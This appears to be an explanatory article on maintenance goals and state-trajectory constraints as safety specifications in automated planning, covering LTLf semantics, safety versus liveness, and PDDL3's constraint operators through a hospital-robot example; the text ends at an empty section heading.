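# Maintenance goals and state-trajectory constraints as safety specifications in automated planning

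## Plans, states and conditions that must hold along the way

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action before it is carried out. A planner is a program that takes a description of the initial state, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Standard test problems involve trucks and aircraft that deliver packages, rovers with limited energy, and a hand that restacks blocks on a table.

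In the simplest kind of planning, the goal describes only the final state. Many practical requirements also concern what happens along the way. For example, a fragile block must never have anything on top of it, no truck should visit the same city twice, and an agent that unpacks a file should pack it again afterwards. Such requirements can be stated as maintenance goals or trajectory constraints. A maintenance goal requires the agent to keep a condition true, or to restore it if it is lost, whereas an ordinary goal requires only that the condition become true once. A trajectory constraint is a condition on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Either can serve as a safety specification when the condition protects people or property.

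### The classical planning problem

*The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) lists the strong simplifying assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the initial state, only the agent changes the world, and every action is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects.

Under these assumptions a problem has four parts, which *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on safe task planning for robots, writes as ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the gate is open". A is the set of actions, I the initial state and G the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and all other facts are false. Every action has preconditions, which must hold in the state where the agent performs it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Facts that the effects don't mention stay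 the same.

A plan is a finite sequence of actions. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define its validity through the states it produces. Starting from s₀ = I, each action aᵢ turns the state sᵢ into the next state sᵢ₊₁, so that a plan of n actions passes through n + 1 states, s₀ to sₙ. This sequence is the plan's state trajectory. The plan is valid if three things hold:

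- each action's preconditions are true in the state where the action occurs;
- the goal G is true in the last state, sₙ;
- the whole sequence s₀, …, sₙ satisfies every constraint in a further set C.

Classical planning in the narrow sense has only the first two clauses. The third brings in trajectory constraints.

Most problems have many valid plans, and planners compare them by cost. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, uses the simplest measure, the number of actions. A plan is optimal if it is valid and no other valid plan has a lower cost. Some planners look for an optimal plan, while others stop at the first valid one they find.

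### A robot, a ward and a gate

A small problem shows how much the third clause matters. A hospital robot takes canisters of a hazardous chemical from a store to a lab. It carries one at a time, loads only in the store and unloads only in the lab. Two routes connect the rooms, and the robot can drive each in both directions. The short one runs through a ward where patients sleep. The other goes from the store through a gate into a yard, then to the lab. The robot can open or close the gate from either side. The gate starts closed and must be closed at the end. Every action costs 1.

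The preconditions of the action "load" are that the robot and the canister are both in the store and the robot is carrying nothing. Its effects are that the canister is on board and no longer in the store. Driving from the store to the ward requires only that the robot be in the store, while driving from the store to the yard also requires the gate to be open. For a single canister, the goal is that the canister is in the lab and the gate is closed.

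The table shows the state trajectories of the two relevant plans, listing each state as the robot's position, the canister's position and the gate's status.

| State | Ward plan: action just taken | Resulting state | Yard plan: action just taken | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | (start) | store, in store, closed | (start) | store, in store, closed |
| s₁ | load | store, on board, closed | load | store, on board, closed |
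| s₂ | drive | **ward, on board, closed** | open gate | store, on board, open |
| s₃ | drive | lab, on board, closed | drive | yard, on board, open |
| s₄ | unload | lab, in lab, closed | close gate | yard, on board, closed |
| s₅ | | | drive | lab, on board, closed |
| s₆ | | | unload | lab, in lab, closed |

Both plans are valid by the classical definition. The ward plan has 4 actions and the yard plan has 6, so the ward plan is preferred when the goal is the only requirement. (Loading after opening the gate, instead of before, gives a second yard plan of the same length.) If we also require that no canister is ever in the ward, the ward plan is no longer valid because it violates this condition in state s₂, and the yard plan becomes the shortest valid plan.

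The two plans end in identical states. If a goal refers only to the last state and uses only the facts already in the model, either both plans satisfy it or neither does, however much a designer refines it. One solution is to add a fact that records whether a canister has ever been in the ward, and some methods for handling constraints do this automatically.

The best-known examples of harmful plans differ somewhat from the ward case. Weld and Etzioni imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. They also imagine a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, discuss a robot that breaks a vase standing on its shortest path, and they attribute such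 outcomes to underspecified objectives. All three kinds of damage remain when the plan ends, so a fuller goal could in principle have excluded them by requiring that the highway be clear, the documents present and the vase intact. But the person giving the order would have to think of every such condition beforehand. The ward case is worse in one respect, because no list of final conditions would help.

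### Reaching, keeping, restoring and preferring

Asking a planner to "respect" a condition can mean any of four things, which lead to different plans.

A goal to reach a condition requires only that the condition be true when the plan ends, whether or not it held earlier. An example is "The canister is in the lab." Classical goals can express only this kind of requirement.

A condition that must never be broken has to be true in every state. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study the simplest form of this requirement, a formula that must be false in the initial state and after every action. The ban on canisters in the ward is an example. If the agent can't reach its goal without breaking the condition, no valid plan exists, as intended. Weld and Etzioni want their software agent to refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to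 do it is to delete valuable documents.

Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraint forbids the agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start, but doesn't require the condition to be true at the start. Suppose someone has already left another canister in the ward. "No canister is ever in the ward" is then false in s₀, so no plan can satisfy it. `dont-disturb` still permits the yard plan, because the robot adds no new violation. Weld and Etzioni chose this reading partly because any set of such conditions is consistent, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. However, it also means that the agent ignores dangers it didn't create.

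*Restore it.* The condition may fail for a while, provided that it becomes true again. For example, the yard plan leaves the gate open in s₂ and s₃, which is harmless as long as the robot shuts it. Requiring instead that the gate is never open would rule out the yard plan and, together with the ban on the ward, leave no plan at all. Asking for too much protection can therefore be as serious a mistake as asking for too little.

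In the canister problem, the designer knows that the gate starts closed and can put "gate closed" into the goal. Weld and Etzioni wanted a more general rule that could cover all the files on a disk. Their `restore` takes the initial state as its reference point. Any files that were compressed when the agent received its order should be compressed again when it finishes, unless the order requires otherwise. The agent need not compress files that were uncompressed at the start.

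An agent may also have to restore a condition that something else has broken. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) argue in *Maintainability* that "maintain" should then require less than "always true". One of their examples is a database with consistency rules, such as that every employee's department must exist. An outside user can delete a record and break a rule before the system can act. Automatic follow-up changes then restore consistency, provided that no further updates arrive in the meantime. Another example is a robot that should have no obstacle in front of it while an adversary keeps putting one there. If the condition had to hold in every state, both systems would fail because of events they don't control. A fixed sequence of actions is also of limited use, because nobody knows in advance when the disturbance will come. The agent needs a rule that gives an action for each state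 it may reach.

A condition can also be treated as a preference, so that a plan that breaks it remains valid but counts as worse. The hospital might want canisters kept out of the ward but accept the short route through it when the long one is too slow. *Fifth International Planning Competition* (Gerevini, Bonet and Givan, 2006) includes the proposal by Gerevini and Derek Long that added such preferences and strict trajectory constraints to PDDL, the standard input language of planners. In the resulting version, PDDL3, the person writing a problem can attach a numerical penalty to each preference.

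Requests to reach, keep or restore a condition specify when it should be true, whereas a preference specifies how much it matters if it isn't. Gerevini and Long note that their sample conditions, including the one about fragile blocks, could be stated as either strict or soft constraints. For a safety specification, this choice is at least as important as the wording of the condition. If the condition is soft, a planner that minimises total cost will send the canister through the ward whenever the penalty is smaller than the saving.

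### Why not put the ban into the preconditions?

Nothing so far proves that planners need a new kind of condition. The designer could solve the canister problem by keeping the goal unchanged and requiring the robot to be empty before it drives into the ward. This takes two edits to the actions, because the robot can enter the ward from the store or the lab.

A designer can make mistakes even with only two edits. If she thinks only of the outward trip, she will forget to restrict the drive from the lab, and the model will allow the robot to go round by the yard and carry its canister into the ward from the other end. If she forbids every drive into the ward, she also stops an empty robot from taking the short way back for its next canister, which does no harm. Later changes to the model are a bigger problem. A second robot, a new door between the yard and the ward, or permission to load canisters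 in the ward would each add an action that needs the same restriction, and whoever made the change would have to remember to include it.

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) gives a case in which the gap is harder to see. The paper uses planning to generate political and economic scenarios, and its running example is a much simplified oil crisis modelled on 1973. An oil cartel imposes an embargo while its members are coordinated, and later it splits. Both actions' preconditions are met, because the cartel is coordinated when each action occurs. But the embargo stays in force after the split, which leaves a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. Neither precondition catches this contradiction, because a precondition applies only in the state where its own action occurs. One could fix this by adding the precondition "no embargo in force" to the split and to every other action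 that could divide the cartel. A trajectory constraint that an embargo requires a coordinated cartel needs to be written only once, and it applies to every state.

Finding the right precondition for an action can take some work because the action's effects may depend on the circumstances. In one version of the blocks problem, the hand can put down either a single block or a tower of two. Suppose a certain block must never be clear, meaning it must always have something on top of it. Mantenoglou and colleagues work out that the putting-down action makes a block clear if the block is put down on its own or is the upper block of the tower. A precondition that covers only the obvious first case would allow violations in the second.

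Steinmetz and colleagues concede that extra preconditions could in principle enforce the avoidance of dangerous situations, but they consider it easier and much more natural to state the condition to avoid directly. A program can then add the preconditions automatically. The crudest method adds the ban to the preconditions of every action, and to the goal so that the last state is also checked. In the canister problem, a loaded robot could still drive into the ward, but no further action would be applicable and the goal would not be met. This method is correct and spares the designer the search for dangerous actions. However, Steinmetz and colleagues found that it carries a large overhead and is often not effective in practice, which is one reason researchers have looked for better methods.

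Weld and Etzioni raised a related objection to reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings without planning ahead. Engineers who try to make such an agent safe by careful design must repeat the work for each goal it might pursue, and again for each user with a different idea of harm. Hand-written preconditions have the same problem when two hospitals share a model of the robot but forbid different things.

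Writing safety rules as preconditions also makes it harder to tell whether a failed plan was impossible to execute or only forbidden. A closed gate physically blocks the robot, while only a hospital rule prevents it from carrying a canister through the ward. Gerevini and Long had this difference in mind when they allowed constraints in the general description of a domain, since some rules that every valid plan must obey are safety conditions or operating procedures rather than physical limits. *SLoSa* (2026), which trains small language models to write plans for robots, uses a verifier that separates the two kinds of failure. It first checks whether the plan can be executed and, if not, records a precondition violation. If the plan is executable, the verifier then tests the safety constraints against the complete trajectory. The ward plan would pass the first check and reach its goal, but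 be recorded as a safety violation. If the ban were a precondition, the same plan would be recorded as a precondition violation, just like an attempt to drive through the closed gate.

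## Safety and liveness for plans that end

To test a constraint against a complete trajectory, a verifier needs the constraint in a form that is either true or false of that trajectory. Most researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Many programs, such as operating systems, run indefinitely, so LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences of states. A plan has a last state, so for plans researchers use LTLf, which applies the same formulas to finite sequences. This changes what several formulas mean and lets a planner satisfy a safety condition by ending the plan before a violation occurs.

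### The formulas

An LTLf formula combines atomic facts, such as "the gate is open", with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and operators that refer to later states. A formula is true or false at a given position in a trajectory. An atomic fact is true at position i if it is true in state sᵢ, and a trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

*Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (Zhu and De Giacomo, 2022) defines all the operators in the table below except weak until, which comes from *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026). The trajectory runs from s₀ to sₙ. The examples use the hospital robot's yard plan, which has seven states, s₀ to s₆. The gate is open only in s₂ and s₃, and the robot is in the yard only in s₃ and s₄.

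| Operator | True at position i if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next, ○p | i < n and p is true at i + 1 | ○(gate open) is true at s₁ and false at s₀ |
| Weak next, ●p | i = n, or p is true at i + 1 | ●(gate open) is false at s₀ but true at s₆, where the plan ends |
| Until, p U q | q is true at some position j from i to n, and p is true at every position from i to j − 1 | (robot in store) U (gate open) is true at s₀, because the robot is in the store in s₀ and s₁ and the gate is open in s₂ |
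| Weak until, p W q | p U q is true, or p is true at every position from i to n | (robot not in yard) W (gate open) is true at s₀. It is also true of the ward plan, where the gate never opens and the robot never enters the yard |
| Eventually, ◇p | p is true at some position from i to n | ◇(canister in lab) is true at s₀ because of s₆ |
| Always, □p | p is true at every position from i to n | □(canister not in ward) is true at s₀. It is false of the ward plan because of that plan's s₂ |

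Next and until are enough to define the other temporal operators. For example, ◇p is shorthand for "true U p", □p for ¬◇¬p, and ●p for ¬○¬p. Removing the upper limit n gives LTL on infinite trajectories. Every state then has a successor, so next and weak next mean the same thing.

### Two kinds of property on infinite trajectories

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad doesn't happen, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalized the distinction in 1985, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor recount in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024). In this setting, a property is a set of infinite trajectories. It is a safety property if every trajectory outside the set has a finite beginning, or prefix, with no continuation in the set. It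 is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation in the set.

Alpern and Schneider stated this in terms of distance, where two trajectories are closer the longer they agree before diverging. A safety property contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members, and a liveness property has members arbitrarily close to every trajectory.

The formula □(canister not in ward) is a safety property, because once a canister has been in the ward, nothing the robot does later can undo the violation. ◇(canister in lab) is a liveness property, because the canister could still arrive however long it has been elsewhere. □(gate open → ◇ gate closed) is also a liveness property, and it requires the gate to close eventually after each opening.

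Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. An example is (robot not in yard) U (gate open), read over an infinite trajectory. If the robot enters the yard before the gate has ever been open, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. But if the robot waits in the store forever and nobody opens the gate, the trajectory also violates the property, and no finite part of it shows this. The formula is equivalent to the conjunction of (robot not in yard) W (gate open), which is a safety property, and ◇(gate open), which is a liveness property.

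Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let S be the set of infinite trajectories whose finite prefixes all have a continuation in P. S is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L contain P and every trajectory outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside S and are therefore in L. A trajectory in both S and L must be in P, since everything else in L lies outside S.

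### What changes when the trajectory is finite

If a plan ends without the canister ever reaching the lab, ◇(canister in lab) is false for good, although on infinite trajectories no finite sequence of states could refute it. The same states could have been the start of a longer, successful plan, so the refutation depends on the plan being over. LTLf is a logic of completed trajectories, so a monitor of an execution still in progress needs a verdict of "undecided" in addition to true and false.

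Formulas that combine "always" and "eventually" change meaning more when trajectories are finite. On an infinite trajectory, □◇p means that p is true infinitely often, while ◇□p means that p is true from some point onward. Amjad and colleagues describe a light that alternates between on and off, which satisfies □◇(light on) but not ◇□(light on). On a finite trajectory, both formulas mean only that p is true in the last state. No state follows the last one, so ◇p and □p are each true there exactly when p is. If p is true in the last state, both formulas are true of the whole trajectory, because every earlier state is eventually followed by the last one. If p is false there, both are false. Whether a finite trajectory of the alternating light satisfies these formulas therefore depends only on whether the light is on in the last state.

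*First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) gives an example in which each academic reviewer must reach a moment after which every submission they review will eventually have an evaluation. On a finite trajectory, this amounts to a deadline at the last state.

The collapse affects maintenance goals that ask an agent to restore a condition. □◇(gate closed) looks like a good translation of "whenever the gate is open, shut it again", but for a plan it is equivalent to the ordinary goal "gate closed". The robot could leave the gate open from its first action until its last. To rule that out, a designer can set a deadline:

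□(gate open → ○(gate closed ∨ ○ gate closed))

This requires the gate to be closed within two steps of any state in which it is open. The yard plan satisfies this because the gate is open in s₂ and s₃ and closed in s₄.

The two kinds of next give different results if the robot stops in s₂ with the gate just opened. The plan then violates the rule as written, because ○ requires a next state and there is none. If ● replaces ○, the same plan satisfies the rule. No plan can satisfy □○p, because ○p is false in the last state of every plan.

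### Defining safety for finite trajectories

The definition of safety for infinite trajectories carries over almost word for word to finite ones. In *A First-Order Logic Characterization of Safety and Co-Safety Languages*, Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022) call a set of finite trajectories a safety property if every trajectory outside it has a prefix with no finite continuation in the set. They count the prefix itself as a continuation.

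For nonempty trajectories, this is the same as requiring the set to be prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every prefix of each trajectory in it. If a safety property excluded a prefix of some trajectory, that prefix would have an irreparable beginning. The full trajectory would share that beginning, so the property would exclude it too. Conversely, if a set is prefix-closed, no trajectory outside it has a continuation inside it.

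□p passes the test, as do PDDL3's "always" and "at-most-once". ◇p fails because the complete yard plan satisfies ◇(canister in lab) but its first six states do not. The gate rule passes when written with ●. It fails with ○ because the whole yard plan satisfies that version but the part up to s₂ violates it.

On infinite trajectories, the form of a formula can show that it expresses a safety property. Safety-LTL formulas use "not" only in front of atomic facts, and their only temporal operators are next, weak next and release. (p R q, "p releases q", means that q stays true up to and including the first state where p is true, or throughout if p never is.) These formulas express exactly the safety properties that LTL can express. Edward Chang and colleagues sketched a proof in 1992. Cimatti and colleagues found papers as late as 2021 that presented the question as open, and supplied a complete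 proof.

Cimatti and colleagues showed that, even with the same restriction, Safety-LTL can express every LTLf formula on finite trajectories. This is because the strong next formula ○true is false in the last state and true in all the others, so it can be used to identify the end of the plan. For example, □(p ∨ ○true) has the form of an "always" condition but is equivalent to the goal "p at the end", because ○true satisfies the disjunction in every state except the last. Without strong next, the remaining formulas express exactly the safety properties of LTLf. A designer can therefore ensure that a Safety-LTL rule is a safety property by using weak next instead.

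Zhu and De Giacomo describe another approach, which De Giacomo and colleagues took in 2021. They kept all the formulas of LTLf but changed what it means to satisfy one. A trajectory, finite or infinite, satisfies φ *on all prefixes* if each of its nonempty finite prefixes satisfies φ when read as a complete trajectory. Every formula then defines a safety property. For example, "p in the last state" becomes □p, because each state is the last state of some prefix. Some sensible formulas become absurd under this reading. ◇(canister in lab), for instance, requires the canister to be in the lab in s₀, because s₀ alone is a prefix.

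De Giacomo and colleagues proved that this reading can express every first-order safety property, meaning every safety property that LTL can express on infinite trajectories. Two older results that Cimatti and colleagues cite help explain why. Any safety property in LTL is equivalent to □α, where α refers only to the present and the past. Whether α is true at a given point depends only on the prefix up to that point, and some LTLf formula φ is true of exactly the prefixes that end at a point where α is true. "α is true at every point" is therefore the same condition as "every prefix satisfies φ". This reading cannot express safety properties that need a kind of counting, such as "the light is on in every even-numbered state, whatever it does in the others".

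In *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) write ∀φ for this reading and ∃φ for the requirement that at least one prefix satisfy φ. The same automaton can check both. It reads the states one at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the prefix so far satisfies φ. ∃φ requires it to accept at least once, and ∀φ requires it to accept after every state. Building the automaton can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though for several common patterns its size is only polynomial.

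The logic LTLf+, from *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), adds two more options for infinite trajectories. ∀∃φ means that infinitely many prefixes satisfy φ, and ∃∀φ means that all but finitely many do. These restore the distinction that finite trajectories lose. If φ is "the light is on in the last state", the alternating light satisfies ∀∃φ but not ∃∀φ. LTLf+ has the same expressive power as LTL, a result that *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) relies on. In 2026, Weinhuber and colleagues published the first procedure for translating LTL formulas into LTLf+. It rewrites the LTL formula into a normal form, which may be exponentially longer, and then translates the normal form in linear time. Translating a formula into an automaton is still doubly exponential, but designers can now use automata for finite sequences on tasks with no end, such as permanent surveillance.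 These automata are much easier to build and minimise than those for infinite sequences.

### Why safety needs a goal beside it

Because safety properties are prefix-closed, cutting a plan short never makes it violate one. The shortest plan is the empty one, which has no actions and only the state s₀, so it satisfies every safety property that s₀ doesn't already violate. A planner with only safety conditions to meet that tries to keep plan cost low will return this plan. Weld and Etzioni give the example of an agent that satisfies all their `dont-disturb` conditions by doing nothing. Adding a goal rules out the empty plan unless s₀ already satisfies the goal.

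A goal may not help if it applies only under a condition that the agent can make false by stopping. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean a living room and a bedroom but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. Since the cat might sit in a dirty room for ever, the designer assumes that it eventually leaves each room. The specification becomes "if the assumptions hold, the robot cleans both rooms". Under LTLf semantics, the robot can satisfy this specification by ending the execution on its first move. The cat is in one of the rooms in that single state, so the assumption that it eventually leaves that room is false, which makes the conditional true even though the robot has cleaned nothing.

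Camacho and colleagues solve this by applying the assumptions to the whole infinite future and only the robot's objective to the finite part. They also prove that if the assumptions are safety formulas, the simple conditional is enough to decide whether a solution exists, provided that weak next replaces strong next in the assumptions. With strong next, an assumption such as "a clean room is still clean in the next state" would become false as soon as the robot stopped in a clean room, so the robot could satisfy the conditional without doing its task.

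### Stopping just before the harm

A plan can reach its goal and satisfy an "always" constraint in every state, yet still cause the harm the constraint was meant to prevent after it ends. Suppose the hospital installs a conveyor belt from the store to the ward, and the robot's goal is to clear the store. The robot puts the canister on the belt and the plan ends. The plan is valid because the store is empty and no canister has been in the ward. Two steps later, the belt has carried the canister into the ward.

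This can't happen in a strictly classical model, because only the agent's actions change anything and the last state lasts forever. But if the real belt keeps moving, the model just omits the harm. If a model includes changes that continue by themselves, the outcome depends on how far the constraint extends. In Zhu and De Giacomo's framework, the environment must obey its rules over an infinite trajectory, but the agent's task covers only the states before it performs a special "stop" action. A safety condition in the task would also end at that point.

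The most direct remedy is to require that the plan end in a state from which the condition stays true if the agent does nothing more. A program can compute these states by starting with all states in which the condition is true and repeatedly removing any state that leads out of the set when the agent is idle, until nothing changes. In the example, it first removes the state with the canister halfway along the moving belt, then the one with the canister at the start. Under this requirement, the robot would have to switch the belt off first or take the canister to the lab through the yard.

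The idle test may be too strict for an agent that stays active. Suppose the robot can stop the belt from the store at any time. The state with the canister at the start of the belt still fails the test, even though the robot could prevent the harm from there. A weaker requirement is that the plan end in a state from which the agent *can* keep the condition true, whatever the environment does. These states form the agent's winning region. Zhu and De Giacomo use winning regions for a related purpose: their cleaning robot stays in states from which it can both finish the cleaning and recharge its battery. After a plan ends, the weaker requirement ensures safety only if the agent keeps running and its next task includes the same constraint. Otherwise, the robot could meet the requirement, switch itself off beside the moving belt, and let the canister poison the ward.

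Aminof and colleagues' combined task ∃φ₁ ∧ ∀φ₂ avoids the problem because it is defined over infinite trajectories. Some prefix must reach the goal φ₁, and every prefix must satisfy the safety condition φ₂, including those that extend beyond the goal. The solution is a strategy for acting indefinitely, which is harder to compute than a finite plan.

A designer can also use simpler measures that give partial protection. She can require the plan to end with a fixed number of waiting steps. Two steps would be enough to reveal the harm the belt causes, but a slower belt would need more. She can also write □(canister on moving belt → ○ canister not on moving belt), with strong next, so that a plan violates the constraint if it ends while the canister is on the moving belt. Such constraints catch only the delayed harms she has thought of. The idle test doesn't require her to list harms in advance,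 but some systems have few states that pass it. A drone in flight can't pass until it lands, so under that test every valid plan for it must include a landing.

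## The hard constraint operators of PDDL3 and the 2006 competition

Until 2005, a PDDL goal could refer only to the last state of a plan. In *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2005) proposed ten operators for conditions on the whole trajectory. They wrote the extension for the Fifth International Planning Competition, held in 2006. Their main concern was plan quality, and safety conditions appear in the proposal as one of several uses.

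PDDL splits a planning task into a domain file, which describes the actions, and a problem file, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. PDDL3 adds a section for constraints. For the hospital robot, it might look like this:

```
(:constraints
  (and (forall (?c - canister)
         (always (not (and (robot-at ward) (on-board ?c)))))
       (at-most-once (open gate))))
```

The first constraint keeps the robot out of the ward whenever it is carrying a canister. The second allows the gate to be open for at most one continuous period. Both are hard constraints, so a plan that breaks either is invalid. The designer can turn either into a preference by wrapping it in another keyword.

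### The ten operators

PDDL can describe actions that take time, so Gerevini and Long attach a time to every state. A trajectory is a list of pairs (s₀, 0), (s₁, t₁), …, (sₙ, tₙ), with one new state for each happening. A happening is a time at which one or more actions start, end or take effect. In plans without durations, the numbers in the operators are counts of happenings. A deadline of 10 allows ten happenings, each of which can contain one action or several simultaneous ones.

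In the table, φ and ψ are formulas about a single state. LTLf has no clock, so the formulas for the two deadline operators count each happening as one step and use a deadline of 2. The letter d stands for an auxiliary fact that the problem file switches on at a fixed time, whatever the planner does. For `hold-during`, the file also switches it off later.

| Operator | Requirement | LTLf form | When a violation becomes final |
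|---|---|---|---|
| `at end` φ | φ is true in sₙ | ◇□φ | When the plan ends |
| `always` φ | φ is true in every state | □φ | In the first state where φ is false |
| `sometime` φ | φ is true in at least one state | ◇φ | When the plan ends |
| `within` t φ | φ is true in some state no later than time t | φ ∨ ○(φ ∨ ○φ) | When the deadline passes, or when the plan ends before it |
| `at-most-once` φ | The states where φ is true form at most one unbroken run | □(φ → (φ W □¬φ)) | When φ becomes true for a second time |
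| `sometime-after` φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or a later one | □(φ → ◇ψ) | When the plan ends |
| `sometime-before` φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | ¬φ W (ψ ∧ ¬φ) | When φ becomes true too early |
| `always-within` t φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true in the same state or at most t later | □(φ → (ψ ∨ ○(ψ ∨ ○ψ))) | When a deadline passes, or when the plan ends with ψ still due |
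| `hold-during` t₁ t₂ φ | φ is true from t₁ until just before t₂ | □(d → φ) | In the first state in that period where φ is false |
| `hold-after` t φ | φ is true after time t | □(d → ◇φ) | When the plan ends |

The table's formula for `at-most-once` uses the weak until, W, where Gerevini and Long use the strong until, U. Strong until requires a later state from which φ stays false. Suppose the robot opens the gate once and the plan ends with the gate still open. This plan satisfies `at-most-once` by their definition, since the gate has only one open period, but it violates their formula. Gerevini and colleagues include a description of the planner MIPS-BDD that repeats the strong version. A designer who relies on a translation into temporal logic should therefore check which formula it uses.

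The formula for `hold-after` is weaker than its description. Gerevini and Long describe the operator as requiring φ to be true after time t, but they translate it through `sometime-after`, with d true from t onward. If the plan lasts beyond t, d is still true in the last state, so □(d → ◇φ) requires only that φ be true there. A robot told to keep the gate closed after 8 p.m. could open it repeatedly during the night, as long as it finished with the gate closed. MIPS-BDD enforces φ in every step after t, which matches the description. A designer can express this meaning with `always` (d implies φ).

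The position of "for all" can also change the meaning. "Sometime, all blocks are on the table" requires a single state in which every block is on the table. "For every block, sometime it is on the table" allows each block to be on the table in a different state.

### Which violations a planner can catch early

Many planners build a plan one action at a time, starting with the first. They can discard an unfinished plan as soon as it contains a violation that no later actions can repair. Violations of `always`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `hold-during` can never be repaired, because all four express safety properties.

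The initial state can violate a constraint before the planner chooses any action. Mantenoglou and colleagues check whether it breaks an `always` or `sometime-before` constraint and, if so, declare the problem unsolvable. They don't need this check for `at-most-once`, because a single state can't contain two separate periods in which the condition holds. In Gerevini and Long's example of `sometime-before`, a truck may visit city A only after visiting city B, and they add that no truck starts in A. A truck that started in A would violate the constraint immediately, since no state comes before the initial one.

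With `at end`, `sometime` and `sometime-after`, an unfinished plan always has some imaginable continuation that satisfies the formula, although it may take a search to find out that the available actions can't produce one. The planner therefore has to treat these constraints as requirements still to be achieved. The compiler that Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021) describe in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* follows this division. It adds preconditions to actions to block irreparable violations, and it adds the remaining requirements to the goal.

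A plan violates `within` or `always-within` if it misses the deadline or ends before the deadline with the condition still unmet. Once the deadline is missed, continuing the plan cannot undo the violation. This makes `always-within` the natural operator for requiring that a condition be restored. In PDDL3, the rule that an open gate must be closed within two steps is `always-within 2 (open gate) (not (open gate))`.

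### What "at most once" counts

Suppose the robot has to deliver two canisters and no canister may pass through the ward. The designer wants the gate to stay closed as much as possible, so she adds `at-most-once (open gate)`. The robot carries one canister at a time, so it has to make two loaded trips through the gate.

One way is to close the gate after each crossing and return empty through the ward. The robot carries out the six actions of the yard plan, returns to the store in two drives and repeats the six actions. The other way is to leave the gate open after the first crossing and close it only after the second.

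| | Gate closed after each crossing | Gate left open between crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 14 | 12 |
| States in which the gate is open | s₂, s₃, s₁₀, s₁₁ | s₂ to s₉ |
| `at-most-once (open gate)` | Violated in s₁₀ | Satisfied |
| `always-within 2 (open gate) (not (open gate))` | Satisfied | Violated in s₄ |

The constraint rejects the plan in which the gate is open in four states and accepts the one in which it is open in eight, because `at-most-once` limits the number of periods in which the gate is open but not their length. Every valid plan must leave the gate open between the two loaded crossings, since closing it would make a second opening necessary, so the designer has required what she wanted to prevent. `at-most-once` would be sensible if opening the gate were the hazard, for example because the motor wears out. If the hazard is an open gate, she needs `always-within`.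 No plan for two canisters satisfies both constraints.

The initial state also counts toward an `at-most-once` constraint. Gerevini and Long use one on the truck's position to express "each truck should visit each city at most once". If a truck starts in a city, that stay is its one permitted visit, so it can't return after leaving. A similar constraint on the robot's presence in the store would make the two-canister delivery impossible, because the robot starts there and has to come back for the second canister.

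### Choices in the design of the language

Gerevini and Long did not let designers nest temporal operators. They reasoned that their fixed operators already cover many interesting goals, and they wanted to limit the work for teams entering the competition. The operators `sometime-before`, `sometime-after` and `always-within` each stand for a nested formula that designers often need.

One of their own examples shows what is lost. Whenever a rover's energy is below 5 units, the rover must be at the recharging point within 10 time units:

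```
(always-within 10 (< (energy ?r) 5) (at ?r recharging-point))
```

The rover can satisfy this constraint by driving to the recharging point and leaving again with its battery as low as before. To keep it there until it has recharged, the designer needs an "until" that applies every time the rover arrives. Gerevini and Long suggested such an operator, `always-until`, as a later extension. They also suggested `always-persist`, which would require a condition to last for a minimum time once it became true.

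PDDL3 leaves out "next" because, when several parts of a plan run at the same time, the next state may result from an action unrelated to the condition. If a second robot moves a trolley just after the first opens the gate, the rule "the gate is closed in the next state" fails merely because the trolley moved before the gate was closed. A deadline in time units is less sensitive to such coincidences.

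Gerevini and Long allowed constraints in the domain file as well as the problem file, partly with safety conditions in mind. A hospital can therefore write the ban on canisters in the ward once, in the domain file, and it will apply to every delivery problem that uses that domain.

Formally, PDDL3 treats all hard constraints from the domain and problem files as additional goals. This keeps the definition of a valid plan simple, since its trajectory must satisfy all of them, but it removes the distinction between a safety rule in the domain file and a customer's request in the problem file. If the two conflict, the safety rule has no priority, and the planner can only report that no valid plan exists. A designer who wants to relax a constraint then has to remember which ones are safety rules.

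### Missing facts and invisible actions

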